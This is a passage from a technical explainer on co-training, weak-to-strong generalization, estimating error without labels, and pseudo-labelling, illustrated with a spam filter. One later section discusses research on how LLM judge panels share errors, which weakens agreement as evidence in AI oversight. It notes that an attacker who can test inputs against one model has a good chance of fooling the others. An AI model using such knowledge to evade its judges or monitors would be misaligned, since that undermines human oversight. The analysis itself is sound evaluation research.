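This ε measures growth, whereas the ε in the PAC guarantee is an error rate. The messages on the left are the useful ones, because one classifier is confident about them and the other is not. If there are none, neither classifier can improve the other. Suppose both classifiers recognise 100 of the 500 spam messages and neither recognises 390. The remaining ten, which only one classifier recognises, are just enough for ε = 0.1.

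The two campaigns fail this test too. If S1 contains the pill advertisements and S2 the messages from server A, both sets contain the same 250 messages, and no message is in exactly one set. But the condition holds with ε = 0.1 if just 12 of the pill advertisements come from server B and 12 of the false invoices come from server A, because 238 messages are then in both sets, 238 are in neither, and 24 are in exactly one. Conditional independence would require 250 messages in exactly one set.

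With only two campaigns, those 24 messages also restore weak dependence, with α just under 0.1. With many groups, expansion can hold while weak dependence fails. Balcan and colleagues describe data that fall into equally likely clusters in each view, where every cluster in the first view occurs with only three clusters in the second. Suppose there are 1,000 spam clusters on each side. Under conditional independence, texts from one cluster would arrive from all 1,000 server clusters, but here they arrive from only three, so weak dependence fails completely.

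Co-training can still succeed if the links are well mixed. One labelled text cluster identifies three server clusters. If each of those also has three links, one leads back to the first text cluster and the other two lead to new ones. The next step therefore adds up to six clusters, and the steps after it add up to 12 and then 24. Reaching every cluster then takes at least ten steps, and somewhat more in practice because some links lead back to clusters already labelled. A random graph with three links per node very probably expands this way. This gradual expansion also explains why the original algorithm ran for many rounds, which the 1998 theorem did not explain.

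Expansion resembles conductance, a standard measure of how easily a random walk on a graph escapes from any region. Balcan and colleagues call the condition necessary "to some extent". It requires every pair of sets to expand, but a pair that fails to expand does no harm if the two classifiers never reach it.

### The theorem and its price

The theorem starts from confident sets that contain no mistakes and together cover a share ρ of the data. In each round, the learner collects the unlabelled messages about which at least one classifier is confident, treats them all as spam, and retrains both classifiers on them. At the end it labels a message as spam if either classifier is confident. If spam is ε-expanding, the error falls below a chosen level e, with any desired probability short of certainty, after a number of rounds of order

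(1/ε) · log(1/e) + (1/ε) · (1/ρ).

The proof follows the share p of spam about which both classifiers are confident. While p is no larger than the share that neither recognises, expansion guarantees that at least one classifier recognises a share of (1 + ε)p. Each retrained classifier misses at most ε/8 of that share, so both recognise at least (1 − ε/4)(1 + ε)p, which is at least (1 + ε/2)p. With ε = 0.1 the jointly recognised share grows by at least 5% per round, and takes about 80 rounds to get from 1% to near one half. After that, the same argument applies to the shrinking remainder, which halves at least every 8/ε rounds, or every 80 in this case. (Since the early growth is exponential, the proof seems to support log(1/ρ) in place of the 1/ρ in the theorem.)

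The theorem makes a weaker assumption about the data but a stronger one about the learning algorithms. They must learn from positive examples alone, and whatever they confidently label positive must be positive. For example, if the positive class forms a rectangle in the space of features, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the positive examples it has received, which always lies inside the true one. This learner may miss some spam, but it never flags a legitimate message. Since it uses no negative examples, only spam has to expand, and legitimate mail can be fragmented to any degree.

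Few practical classifiers have this property, and the rectangle learner has it only if its training examples are clean. One legitimate message wrongly added to the positives stretches the rectangle to include that message and everything in between. The theorem also requires very high accuracy. For a final error of 5% and ε = 0.1, each round must produce classifiers that miss at most 0.0625% (ε·e/8) of the examples they learn from. These examples need no human labels, but a small mailbox would not contain enough of them.

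### What a few false links do

Balcan and colleagues also estimate what happens when the two views sometimes disagree, so that a share η of the links join spam to legitimate mail. They define coverage, cov, as the share of spam about which at least one classifier is confident, and opposite coverage, opp, as the share of legitimate mail that the classifiers wrongly treat in the same way. Purity is the share of confidently flagged messages that really are spam. If both classes expand at the same rate ε, each round changes the two shares as follows, with a ceiling of 1:

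cov_new = cov + ε·cov·(1 − cov) + η·(opp_new − opp)

opp_new = opp + ε·opp·(1 − opp) + η·(cov_new − cov)

The middle term is growth within a class. It's nearly proportional to the current share while that share is small and falls to zero as the share approaches 1. The last term is leakage from the other class.

Take ε = 1, so that small shares double every round, and η = 0.01. The filter starts with 1% of spam and no legitimate mail. In the first round coverage rises by about one percentage point, and 1% of that rise leaks across, so opposite coverage becomes 0.01%. That error then doubles every round as well, and receives new leakage on top. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the equations give these values:

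| Round | Spam covered | Legitimate mail wrongly covered | Purity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 98.0% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 72.9% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 13.9% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 25.9% | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| 11 | 100% | 45.0% | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 12 | 100% | 69.8% | 58.9% | 65.1% |

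For the first six rounds, the two shares grow at similar rates, so purity declines slowly, by about half a percentage point per round. Then the filter runs out of new spam to find, but the wrongly covered share is still small enough to keep doubling, so almost everything the filter adds is a mistake. If nobody stops it, the filter eventually flags all mail.

Fewer false links raise the peak accuracy but don't prevent the collapse. With the same starting point, accuracy peaks at about 72% for η = 0.1 and about 99% for η = 0.001. In a mailbox of 1,000 messages, the peak is about 99% with one contradictory message and about 93% with ten.

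Balcan and colleagues simulated the process on artificial graphs with 5,000 clusters of each class in each view, giving every cluster in the first view three links to the second. They tried η = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In all three cases, coverage of the positive class rose exponentially, and accuracy on the negative class fell exponentially after a delay. Overall accuracy began to drop at about the point where the two curves crossed, as the equations predict. This supports the equations, but only on graphs built to match their assumptions, including that false links are random. An adversary would presumably put false links where they lead to the largest group of legitimate mail.

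The equations also suggest when to stop. With equal classes, accuracy peaks when cov + opp = 1, which is when the filter flags half of all mail, the true share of spam. A user who knows that share can therefore stop at the right time without more labels, although anyone who can send large amounts of mail can change the share.

Another remedy is to ask for a few well-chosen labels. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002), in *Active + Semi-Supervised Learning = Robust Multi-View Learning*, built text classification problems in which they could vary the correlation between the views and the share of examples on which the views conflict. None of the semi-supervised algorithms they tested was reliable across the range. Their own algorithm, Co-EMT, also chooses examples for a person to label. It outperformed the others, and they credit this active learning with compensating for correlated views. That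 is consistent with expansion, since a new label can start growth in a group of messages that no link reaches.

### Disagreement instead of separate views

Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, argue that two views matter mainly because they produce two classifiers that disagree. If the classifiers start with error rates e1 and e2, their bound guarantees an improvement in the first round only if the fraction of examples on which they disagree exceeds both e1 + e2/2 and e2 + e1/2. For two filters with 10% error each, this threshold is 15%, and the most they can disagree is 20%, when they never make the same mistake.

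With two classes, the filters disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other right, so their disagreement is e1 + e2 minus twice the share of messages that both get wrong. The condition then simplifies to requiring that the other filter also gets wrong fewer than a quarter of the messages that the more accurate filter gets wrong. Filters that err independently 10% of the time share a tenth of their mistakes, so they easily meet the condition.

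The theorem has limited value, though, as a guarantee for someone with few labels. It assumes at least (2/e²) · ln(2N/δ) labelled examples, where N is the number of candidate rules. For 10% error, a million rules and δ = 0.01, that is about 3,800 labels. By the count given earlier for clean labels, that many labels already bring the error below 0.5% without unlabelled data. The theorem is more useful for explaining why disagreement helps.

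Wang and Zhou also explain why improvement stops. As the classifiers train on each other's labels, they grow more alike, and once they hardly disagree, the process becomes self-training. Wang and Zhou prove that both classifiers eventually converge, but not necessarily to the true rule. This doesn't contradict the 1998 theorem or the expansion theorem, because the assumptions of both rule out the kind of error that becomes permanent here.

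They then return to graphs and derive a necessary and sufficient condition for labelling a given collection correctly. Within each view, an edge joins two messages if they are similar enough for a label to pass between them. If every edge joins messages of the same class, co-training labels everything correctly exactly when each unlabelled message has a path to a labelled one, using edges from either view. If some edges join different classes, the correct labels must also outweigh the incorrect ones at any message both reach. Without further labels, a user can check whether the paths exist, but not whether the edges are right.

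### A student that corrects its teacher

All of these results concern two classifiers that pass labels back and forth. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan apply expansion to a one-way version, where a weak teacher labels some of the examples and a stronger student trains on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization means the student ends up better than the teacher. The student can correct some of the teacher's wrong labels and can also do well on examples the teacher did not label.

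It isn't obvious why either should happen. A powerful student could copy the teacher, mistakes included. Suppose the teacher labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise abstains. A student that counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring all other words, in which case it learns nothing new.

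The analysis depends on neighbours, which are examples that a good student should label alike, such as a review and its paraphrase. The reviews of one class that the teacher has labelled fall into a good set, with correct labels, and a bad set, with wrong ones. Expansion means that any part making up a share s of the good set, with s above some threshold q, has neighbours making up more than c·s of the bad set. If the student labels a review in the good set correctly and gives its neighbours the same label, it also corrects the teacher's mistakes on any neighbours in the bad set. A student that labels neighbours alike could copy the teacher's mistakes only by getting many reviews in the good set wrong too, and so would fit the teacher's labels badly.

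Let α be the teacher's error rate on the labelled part of one class, and d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher there. The student's true error can't exceed d + α in any case. For a student that treats all neighbours alike, Theorem 4.1 replaces this with

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c),

provided that α is below one half, q is small enough and the student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well. If the student treats some reviews differently from their neighbours, the bound rises by 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of such reviews. At α = 0.11 that factor is about 0.28, but at α = 0.33 it is 1.9, so an inaccurate teacher needs a very consistent student.

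Theorem 4.2 covers the examples without a teacher's label. These must have enough neighbours in the good set and enough in the bad set, in the same sense as before. The error of a fully consistent student on them is then at most the larger of q and

(d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

With c = 1 and q = 0, this is the bound for Blum and Mitchell's setting, where the teacher reads only the text and the student reads only the server. Let e be the student's error within one class. The teacher and student make mistakes independently in this setting, so they disagree at rate d = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α. Solving for e gives (d − α)/(1 − 2α). The neighbours of a message are all messages from the same server. A student that reads only the server must give them the same label, so it meets the consistency requirement automatically.

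The theorems also hold, with a stricter form of expansion, for a student that gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. This condition is closer to how real models behave, but it allows every example to have some neighbour that the student gets wrong. The bounds then limit only the average error over the distribution, so they do not protect against an adversary who searches for those neighbours and sends them.

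### The film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested this on the IMDb film review dataset with the "incredible" and "horrible" teacher. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained encoder that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The error figures are the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
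|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion c, good to bad set | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher (d) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Student's error where teacher abstained | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The student made far fewer mistakes than its teacher on negative reviews and slightly more on positive ones. The bounds from a tighter version of Theorem 4.1 predicted both outcomes, since the bound for negative reviews (0.05) is below the teacher's error and the bound for positive reviews (0.37) is above it. In both classes, the student also did much better than guessing on the reviews that the teacher had not labeled.

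The bound agrees impressively well with the result, but the measured expansion is an estimate, not a certified value. Expansion is a minimum over very many sets, and checking them all exactly is computationally intractable (the problem is coNP-complete). The experimenters instead trained many classifiers, measured the expansion of the set each one produced, and kept the lowest value. If an untested set expands less, the true bound is looser. The measurement also requires the true labels to determine which pseudo-labels are wrong. The results come from only one dataset and one very crude teacher.

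### Manufactured views

Many tasks have no natural second view. One example is coreference resolution, the task of deciding which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. The features had no obvious split, so Ng and Cardie (2003), in *Bootstrapping Coreference Classifiers with Multiple Machine Learning Algorithms*, replaced the two views with two different learning algorithms that used the same features. The modern counterparts are two pretrained encoders that read the same text, two prompts given to one language model, or two language models given the same prompt.

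Co-training doesn't need views that look very different. In another example by Balcan and colleagues, the second view is a copy of the first with one of its k features, chosen at random, replaced by a new random value. This violates weak dependence, yet the distribution still expands at a rate of order 1/k, because repeated small changes can lead from any positive example to any other. Two paraphrases of a message are related in much the same way. However, the process is slow, and the theorem still requires classifiers that are never confident and wrong.

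Using two models with different architectures doesn't guarantee nearly independent views. Wang and Zhou provide some evidence that the choice of model matters. Using only the page text of the course collection, they paired a support vector machine first with a neural network and then with naive Bayes. The support vector machine disagreed more with naive Bayes, and also improved more with it. This difference would be hard to explain if every change of architecture gave near-independence. Disagreement helps, but two different architectures won't necessarily produce much of it.

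The film reviews allow a more direct test. The two classifiers are very different, one being a rule that counts two words and the other a linear model on a neural encoder. If they were conditionally independent, and the student was right more often than not, their rate of disagreement on positive reviews could not be lower than the teacher's own error of 0.33. The measured rate was 0.29. The three error figures imply that the student repeated about 59% of the teacher's mistakes on positive reviews, compared with 35% if their mistakes were independent, though this is approximate because the worst figures may come from different runs. Learning from the teacher would not explain this overlap if the views were conditionally independent, because the teacher's mistakes would then be random with respect to the student's view, and training on them could not make the student repeat them.

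Some messages are harder than others, which leads models to share mistakes even when their architectures differ. Suppose 10% of messages are hard, and each of two models gets 60% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Suppose also that on any given message their mistakes are independent. Each model then has an error rate of 7.8%, and both are wrong on 3.6% of messages, about six times the rate they would have if their mistakes were independent across all messages. The models share 47% of their mistakes, well above the quarter that Wang and Zhou's bound allows.

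In a mailbox, the hard messages may be hard to classify because a spammer wrote them to look legitimate. Every model that reads only the text then receives the same misleading input. Two prompts to one language model are probably the worst choice for the two views, since they also share the same training. A model that reads server records instead of the text at least has different information. The spammer chooses the server too, but getting one with a long history of legitimate mail is harder than rewording a message.

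## Estimating error from agreement, without labels

If two classifiers err independently, their agreement rate is evidence of their accuracy, and measuring it requires no labels. Suppose a text filter and a server filter on the half-spam mailbox are both better than chance and as likely to err on spam as on legitimate mail. If the text filter is wrong 10% of the time, the two can agree on at most 90% of messages, and they reach 90% only if the server filter is perfect. So if the two agree on 90%, each must be at least 90% accurate.

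This works because, under conditional independence, the two views are connected only through the label. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, use the standard fact from information theory that the two rules can't share more information with each other than either shares with the label. So if the rules often agree, without simply giving every message the same label, they must reveal a lot about the true label.

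### The 2001 bound

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that learning will succeed, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a particular pair of rules. Dasgupta and colleagues bound the error using only quantities that the user can count in unlabelled data. Their rules may abstain, and the error of a rule is the probability that it is wrong when it gives a label.

Let h1 be the text rule and h2 the server rule. For each label i, take the messages that h2 labels i and on which h1 does not abstain. Let n_i be their number and d_i the share of them to which h1 gives a different label. Let σ(y) be the label that h1 gives most often to messages whose true label is y. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every pair of rules at once. If

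γ_i = 1 − 2d_i − 2s_i

is positive for every label i, then σ matches each true label to a different output, and

Pr[h1 ≠ i | σ(y) = i, h1 does not abstain] ≤ (d_i + s_i) / γ_i.

The term s_i allows for sampling error. With k possible labels, and B bits needed to write down both rules, it is

s_i = √[(B ln 2 + ln(2k/δ)) / (2n_i)].

To sketch the proof, suppose σ is the correct matching and there is no sampling error. Some share of the messages that the server rule labels spam really are spam. The text rule errs on those at its usual rate for spam, because its errors are independent of the server. The two rules therefore disagree on at least that share times the text rule's error rate, so the error rate is at most d_i divided by the share. The share is unknown, but it can't be below γ_i, because the text rule labels legitimate messages "legitimate" more often than "spam", so only true spam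 can push agreement above disagreement.

Suppose the rules disagree on 10% of the messages the server rule labels spam and 10% of those it labels legitimate. With unlimited data, γ_i is 0.8 and the text rule's error is at most 12.5% in each class. With a million candidate rules per view (20 bits each) and δ = 0.01, about 6,700 messages per label reduce s_i to 0.05 and give a bound of 21%. With 500 messages per label, as in the mailbox of 1,000, the bound is 65%, too loose to be useful.

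The bound does not determine which permutation of the labels is correct, because swapping the labels in both rules does not change how often they agree. A few labelled messages are enough to decide. If either the text rule or its swapped version is wrong on at most 12.5% of messages, a majority vote over five randomly chosen labelled messages picks the right version about 98% of the time. The condition on γ_i excludes the trivial pair of rules that call everything spam, since that pair labels no messages legitimate.

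Letting rules abstain keeps good but narrow ones from looking worthless. Suppose a text rule labels only 100 of 10,000 messages, all correctly. If it had to guess on the rest, it would be right about 50.5% of the time overall, which is within one standard error of a coin flip. If we count only the messages it labels, it agrees with an accurate server rule on all 100. This also partly justifies labelling only the examples a classifier is confident about, as co-training and Yarowsky's program do.

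Dasgupta and colleagues turned the bound into an algorithm that extends two lists of simple rules step by step, but they left testing it to later work. They concede that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. Without it, the bound can fail badly, as it does for the two spam campaigns described earlier. The rule for pill advertisements and the rule for server A always agree, so with enough mail the bound on their error approaches zero, yet both miss half of all spam.

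### Three classifiers and no answer key

The agreement rate between two classifiers gives a bound on their error, but not their separate accuracies. An agreement rate of 74% could come from one filter with 90% accuracy and another with 80%, or from a perfect filter and one with 74%. Adding a third classifier makes it possible to work out the accuracy of each.

Code each label as +1 or −1 and multiply each classifier's output by the true label. The product is +1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is b = 2 × accuracy − 1. In the same way, the product of two classifiers' outputs has average e = 2 × agreement − 1. If the classes are balanced and the errors are symmetric and independent, then e12 = b1·b2, and likewise for the other pairs. Three equations in three unknowns give

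b1 = √(e12·e13 / e23).

If three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, their values of b are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two agree on 74% of messages, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of e are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula gives b1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. With 1,000 unlabelled messages, this accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A direct test would need about 145 labelled messages for the same standard error.

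*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses the same triangle to rate paid workers who answer only some of the questions. It measures agreement between two workers on the questions both answered, then rates each worker using the most informative pair of colleagues. Finding the sign of b takes a separate step, because three workers who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with each other as often as workers who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

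An older version of this idea appears in Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which estimates how often clinicians err in recording facts about a patient when nobody knows the true answer. In their model, each observer has a table with the probability of each recorded answer given each true one, and observers err independently given the true answer. The model allows for unbalanced classes, more than two possible answers, and observers who make some mistakes more often than others. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each observer's table, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that it often gives error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable and appear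 even in examples from the 1979 paper.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If the first two classifiers err independently, both are wrong on 2% of messages. If both are wrong on 7% instead, and everything else stays the same, including all three accuracies, their agreement rises from 74% to 84%, e12 rises to 0.68, and the estimates change as follows.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate, 2% shared errors | Estimate, 7% shared errors |
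|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 97.6% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 85.7% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 66.8% |

The first classifier's estimated error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, but it makes as many mistakes as before. The third classifier's estimated error rate is now too high, although it shares no more errors than it did. Collecting more messages makes these wrong estimates more precise. Nobody can detect the problem from the three agreement rates unless the shared errors exceed 8.75% of messages, when the formula gives the first classifier an accuracy above 100%.

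A fourth classifier allows a check. If all four err independently, e12·e34 must equal e13·e24, and extra shared errors between the first two alone would break that equality. But the check can't detect a cause that affects all the classifiers. Suppose 10% of messages in each class look exactly like the other class, and the classifiers judge a message's appearance with independent errors. If their accuracies at judging appearance are the same 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreements are the same as before, so the first classifier's estimated accuracy is again 90%, but its true accuracy is 82%. Agreement measures how accurately the classifiers judge whichever property they judge with independent errors. When a spammer disguises spam well, that property may be whether a message looks like spam rather than whether it is spam.

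### Estimating risk on a new distribution

Because these methods use no labels, they can be applied to data very different from what the classifier was trained on. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate a fixed model's risk on a new distribution from an unlabelled sample. Risk is average loss. It can be the error rate or the average of a graded penalty such as log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

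They assume that each input in the new distribution splits into three views that are independent given the label, and that the loss is the sum of one term per view and a term that does not involve the label. They don't assume that the new distribution resembles the training distribution, that the best classifier is the same for both, or that the model has the correct form. By contrast, the usual remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples typical of the new data, tolerates only small changes in the inputs.

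For every input, each view yields a list of scores, one per possible label. The method averages these lists over the sample, and also averages the products of scores from two and from three different views. Because the views are conditionally independent, each average is a sum over the classes of products whose only unknowns are the class frequencies and each view's typical scores within each class. Tensor decomposition solves these equations, much as the square-root formula does for three classifiers. The method can then calculate the risk from the typical scores. Dawid and Skene's model needs a small set of possible outputs, but this method also handles continuous scores without a full model of their distribution.

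The number of unlabelled examples needed to estimate the error to within ε grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the number of classes, but it doesn't depend on the number of input features. More examples are needed when one class is rare or when two classes produce similar scores. If the views carry no information about the label, the error can't be estimated from any number of unlabelled examples.

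Steinhardt and Liang tested this on handwritten digits that they altered to satisfy the assumption. They built each image by taking every third pixel from each of three different pictures of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then changed the brightness of the test images by a factor that depended on distance from the centre, in steps from no change to severe distortion. The estimates from 10,000 unlabelled test images followed the true risk closely throughout. The obvious alternatives are to use the error on held-out training data, which is valid only if nothing has changed, or the model's uncertainty, which must be well calibrated.

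They also used the estimates to retrain the model without new labels. The retrained model did worse than the original when the distortion was small, probably because of sampling error. When the distortion was large, it was far more robust than the original and did about as well as a model trained with labels on the distorted images. A starting model trained on only 300 labelled images was generally enough, though the results varied more.

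The experiment shows that the equations can be solved with a realistic amount of data, but not how often real data satisfy the three-view assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang call the most restrictive part of their framework. Even digits can violate it, since people write a 4 in more than one way and the style affects several parts of the image at once. Steinhardt and Liang offer an extension for such subclasses, but it requires scores rich enough to distinguish them. They leave open how much dependence the method tolerates and whether two independent views give an upper bound on risk in their setting, like the 2001 bound for plain errors.

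The method also estimates the lowest risk over all matchings of classes to labels, which Steinhardt and Liang call the optimistic risk. So the estimate would not change if the meanings of 0 and 1 were swapped in the new data.

The guarantee holds for any new distribution, however much a spammer changes the wording, servers and links, as long as these stay independent of each other within spam, but the spammer has no reason to keep them independent.

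### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models now often serve as the classifiers, for example when a panel of them judges which of two answers is better. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if they often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on about 12,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between accurate models that shared neither. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed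 a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Such figures depend partly on the questions. If one wrong option is so tempting that 80% of all errors land on it, two models with nothing else in common will match on at least 64% of their joint errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair with how often other models coincide on the same question. This correction helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but it doesn't make agreement reliable evidence of accuracy. The formulas require independence given the label alone, and a tempting wrong answer violates that requirement, whatever makes it tempting.

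In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity on a scale where 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. They also trained larger student models on labels from smaller teachers, the setting described earlier. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers. Both results are correlations, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

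*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the best figures for recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that marks the better answer in each pair. The three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

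We can put these figures into the three-classifier formula. If each judge is 92% accurate and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the two agree on about 93.5% of pairs. The formula then estimates their accuracy at about 97%, which misses more than half of their errors. On a second dataset, about answer safety, the same judges averaged only 71% accuracy with a correlation of 0.60, and the formula would estimate about 91%.

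Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which good judges would all contradict. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among ten smaller open-weight models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so the test is weak evidence about judges that are wrong on 8%.

Using less similar models helps only partly. The errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of just 0.07, but the open-weight models still shared errors with each other. If the other two members of the triangle are open-weight models with 66% accuracy each and an error correlation of 0.20, the formula estimates a frontier judge's accuracy at about 79% when it is actually 92%, so the estimate is now too low instead of too high.

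A common summary of such dependence is the effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with their accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Across all the datasets Kohli tried, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. This is to be expected of Dawid and Skene's method, since it assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

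The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by some of their ten open-weight judges. They reversed the reference label on pairs where judges biased towards one answer position already favoured the worse answer. With 20% of labels reversed, majority decisions were less reliable, but the measured correlation had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, making the panel seem more independent. An attacker who exploits a weakness of only some judges might produce the same pattern.

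Hossain and colleagues recommend checking for shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, and their own methods need about 100. For two of the frontier judges, a set of that size would contain only about five shared mistakes, but it would also measure each judge's accuracy directly, without assuming that their errors are independent. An attacker can also exploit shared mistakes. In the RewardBench figures, when one frontier judge is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. An attacker who can test messages against one model therefore has a good chance of fooling the others.

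## Pseudo-labels: training on a model's own guesses

In self-training, a classifier is trained on the labelled examples and then labels some of the unlabelled ones, which are added to the training set before the process repeats. The labels it assigns are called pseudo-labels. Two classifiers that share most of their mistakes can do little to correct each other, and a classifier that learns from its own labels has no second classifier to correct it. Self-training was the first form of semi-supervised learning, according to Ouali and colleagues, and *DoubleMatch* (2022) dates research in the field back to the 1960s.

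Co-training also uses pseudo-labels, but they come from a classifier with different information. Self-training has no second view, so any improvement must come from an assumption about how the unlabelled examples relate to the labelled ones and to each other, or from an outside check on the labels.

### FixMatch, step by step

A common assumption is consistency, meaning that a small, realistic change to an input should not change its label. Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combine it with pseudo-labels in an unusually simple way. Each training step takes a batch of labelled images and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image u, the method does the following:

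1. Make a weakly altered copy, for example by flipping or slightly shifting the image, and compute the model's probability for each class.
2. If the highest probability is at least a preset threshold τ, take that class, ŷ, as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image in this step.
3. Make a strongly altered copy, for example by distorting the colours and shapes heavily.
4. Train the model to predict ŷ from the strongly altered copy.

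Each unlabelled image contributes the loss

1[max p(y | weak(u)) ≥ τ] · (−log p(ŷ | strong(u))).

The first factor is 1 if the probability reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The total loss is

L = L_labelled + λ · L_unlabelled,

where L_labelled is the average of −log p(y | weak(x)) over the labelled images, L_unlabelled is the average of the expression above over all unlabelled images in the batch, and λ is a fixed weight.

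Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the model gives the weak copy of a photo a 97% probability of being a frog. If it gives the strong copy only 40%, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and the training step raises that 40%. A photo whose weak copy gets 80% adds nothing to the loss. Few photos reach the threshold early in training, so the unlabelled term starts small and grows as the model becomes more confident.

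On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 (four per class). The threshold came from UDA, a slightly earlier method, and *DoubleMatch* notes that strong alterations suited to the type of data were crucial to the gain over older methods. FixMatch gets its extra information from these alterations. Their designer knows that a tilted, discoloured frog is still a frog, and the model learns this from the pairs of copies. Such knowledge is harder to get for spam, because changing one link in a message can turn a real invoice into a false one.

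### How a mistake sustains itself

A confidence threshold removes uncertain labels, which are not always the wrong ones. If a model is calibrated, so that it is right 95% of the time when it assigns a probability of 95%, at most 5% of the labels that pass a 95% threshold are wrong. But training on those labels raises the model's confidence in them whether or not they are correct, so the model may not stay calibrated.

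Wrong pseudo-labels tend to survive because enough of them can cancel the effect of a true label during training. Suppose a filter gives false invoices a 96% probability of being legitimate. With the usual logarithmic loss, each example pushes the model's score for a class in proportion to the gap between the label and the current probability. A pseudo-label of "legitimate" pushes the score in the wrong direction with a strength of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, while a true label of "spam" pushes it in the right direction with a strength of 0.96. The true label's push is 24 times as strong, so 24 similar messages with the wrong pseudo-label are enough to cancel it. Unlabelled messages usually outnumber labelled ones by more than 24 to 1.

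If nothing counteracts the pseudo-labels, the 96% rises towards 100%. Similar messages that were just below the threshold may then pass it and add more wrong labels, which researchers call confirmation bias. Self-training can still correct some of these errors because the examples share features. A false invoice may resemble messages that the filter has already identified as spam, and training on those can reverse the invoice's label.

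### When consistency corrects the labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, work out when that reversal must happen. Earlier theory covered only linear models. In their analysis, a student learns from a fixed set of pseudo-labels and must also give similar inputs the same label, much as FixMatch requires for two copies of an image.

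Their main assumption is a form of expansion. Any small set of examples from one class must have a neighbourhood, the set of all examples similar to some member of it, with at least c times its probability. They also assume that neighbourhoods of different classes hardly overlap. Let μ be the probability that an example has a neighbour with a different true label, and a the error rate of the pseudo-labels. If a is below one third in every class, and c is above 3 and no larger than 1/a for the worst class, the student's error is at most

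2a/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1).

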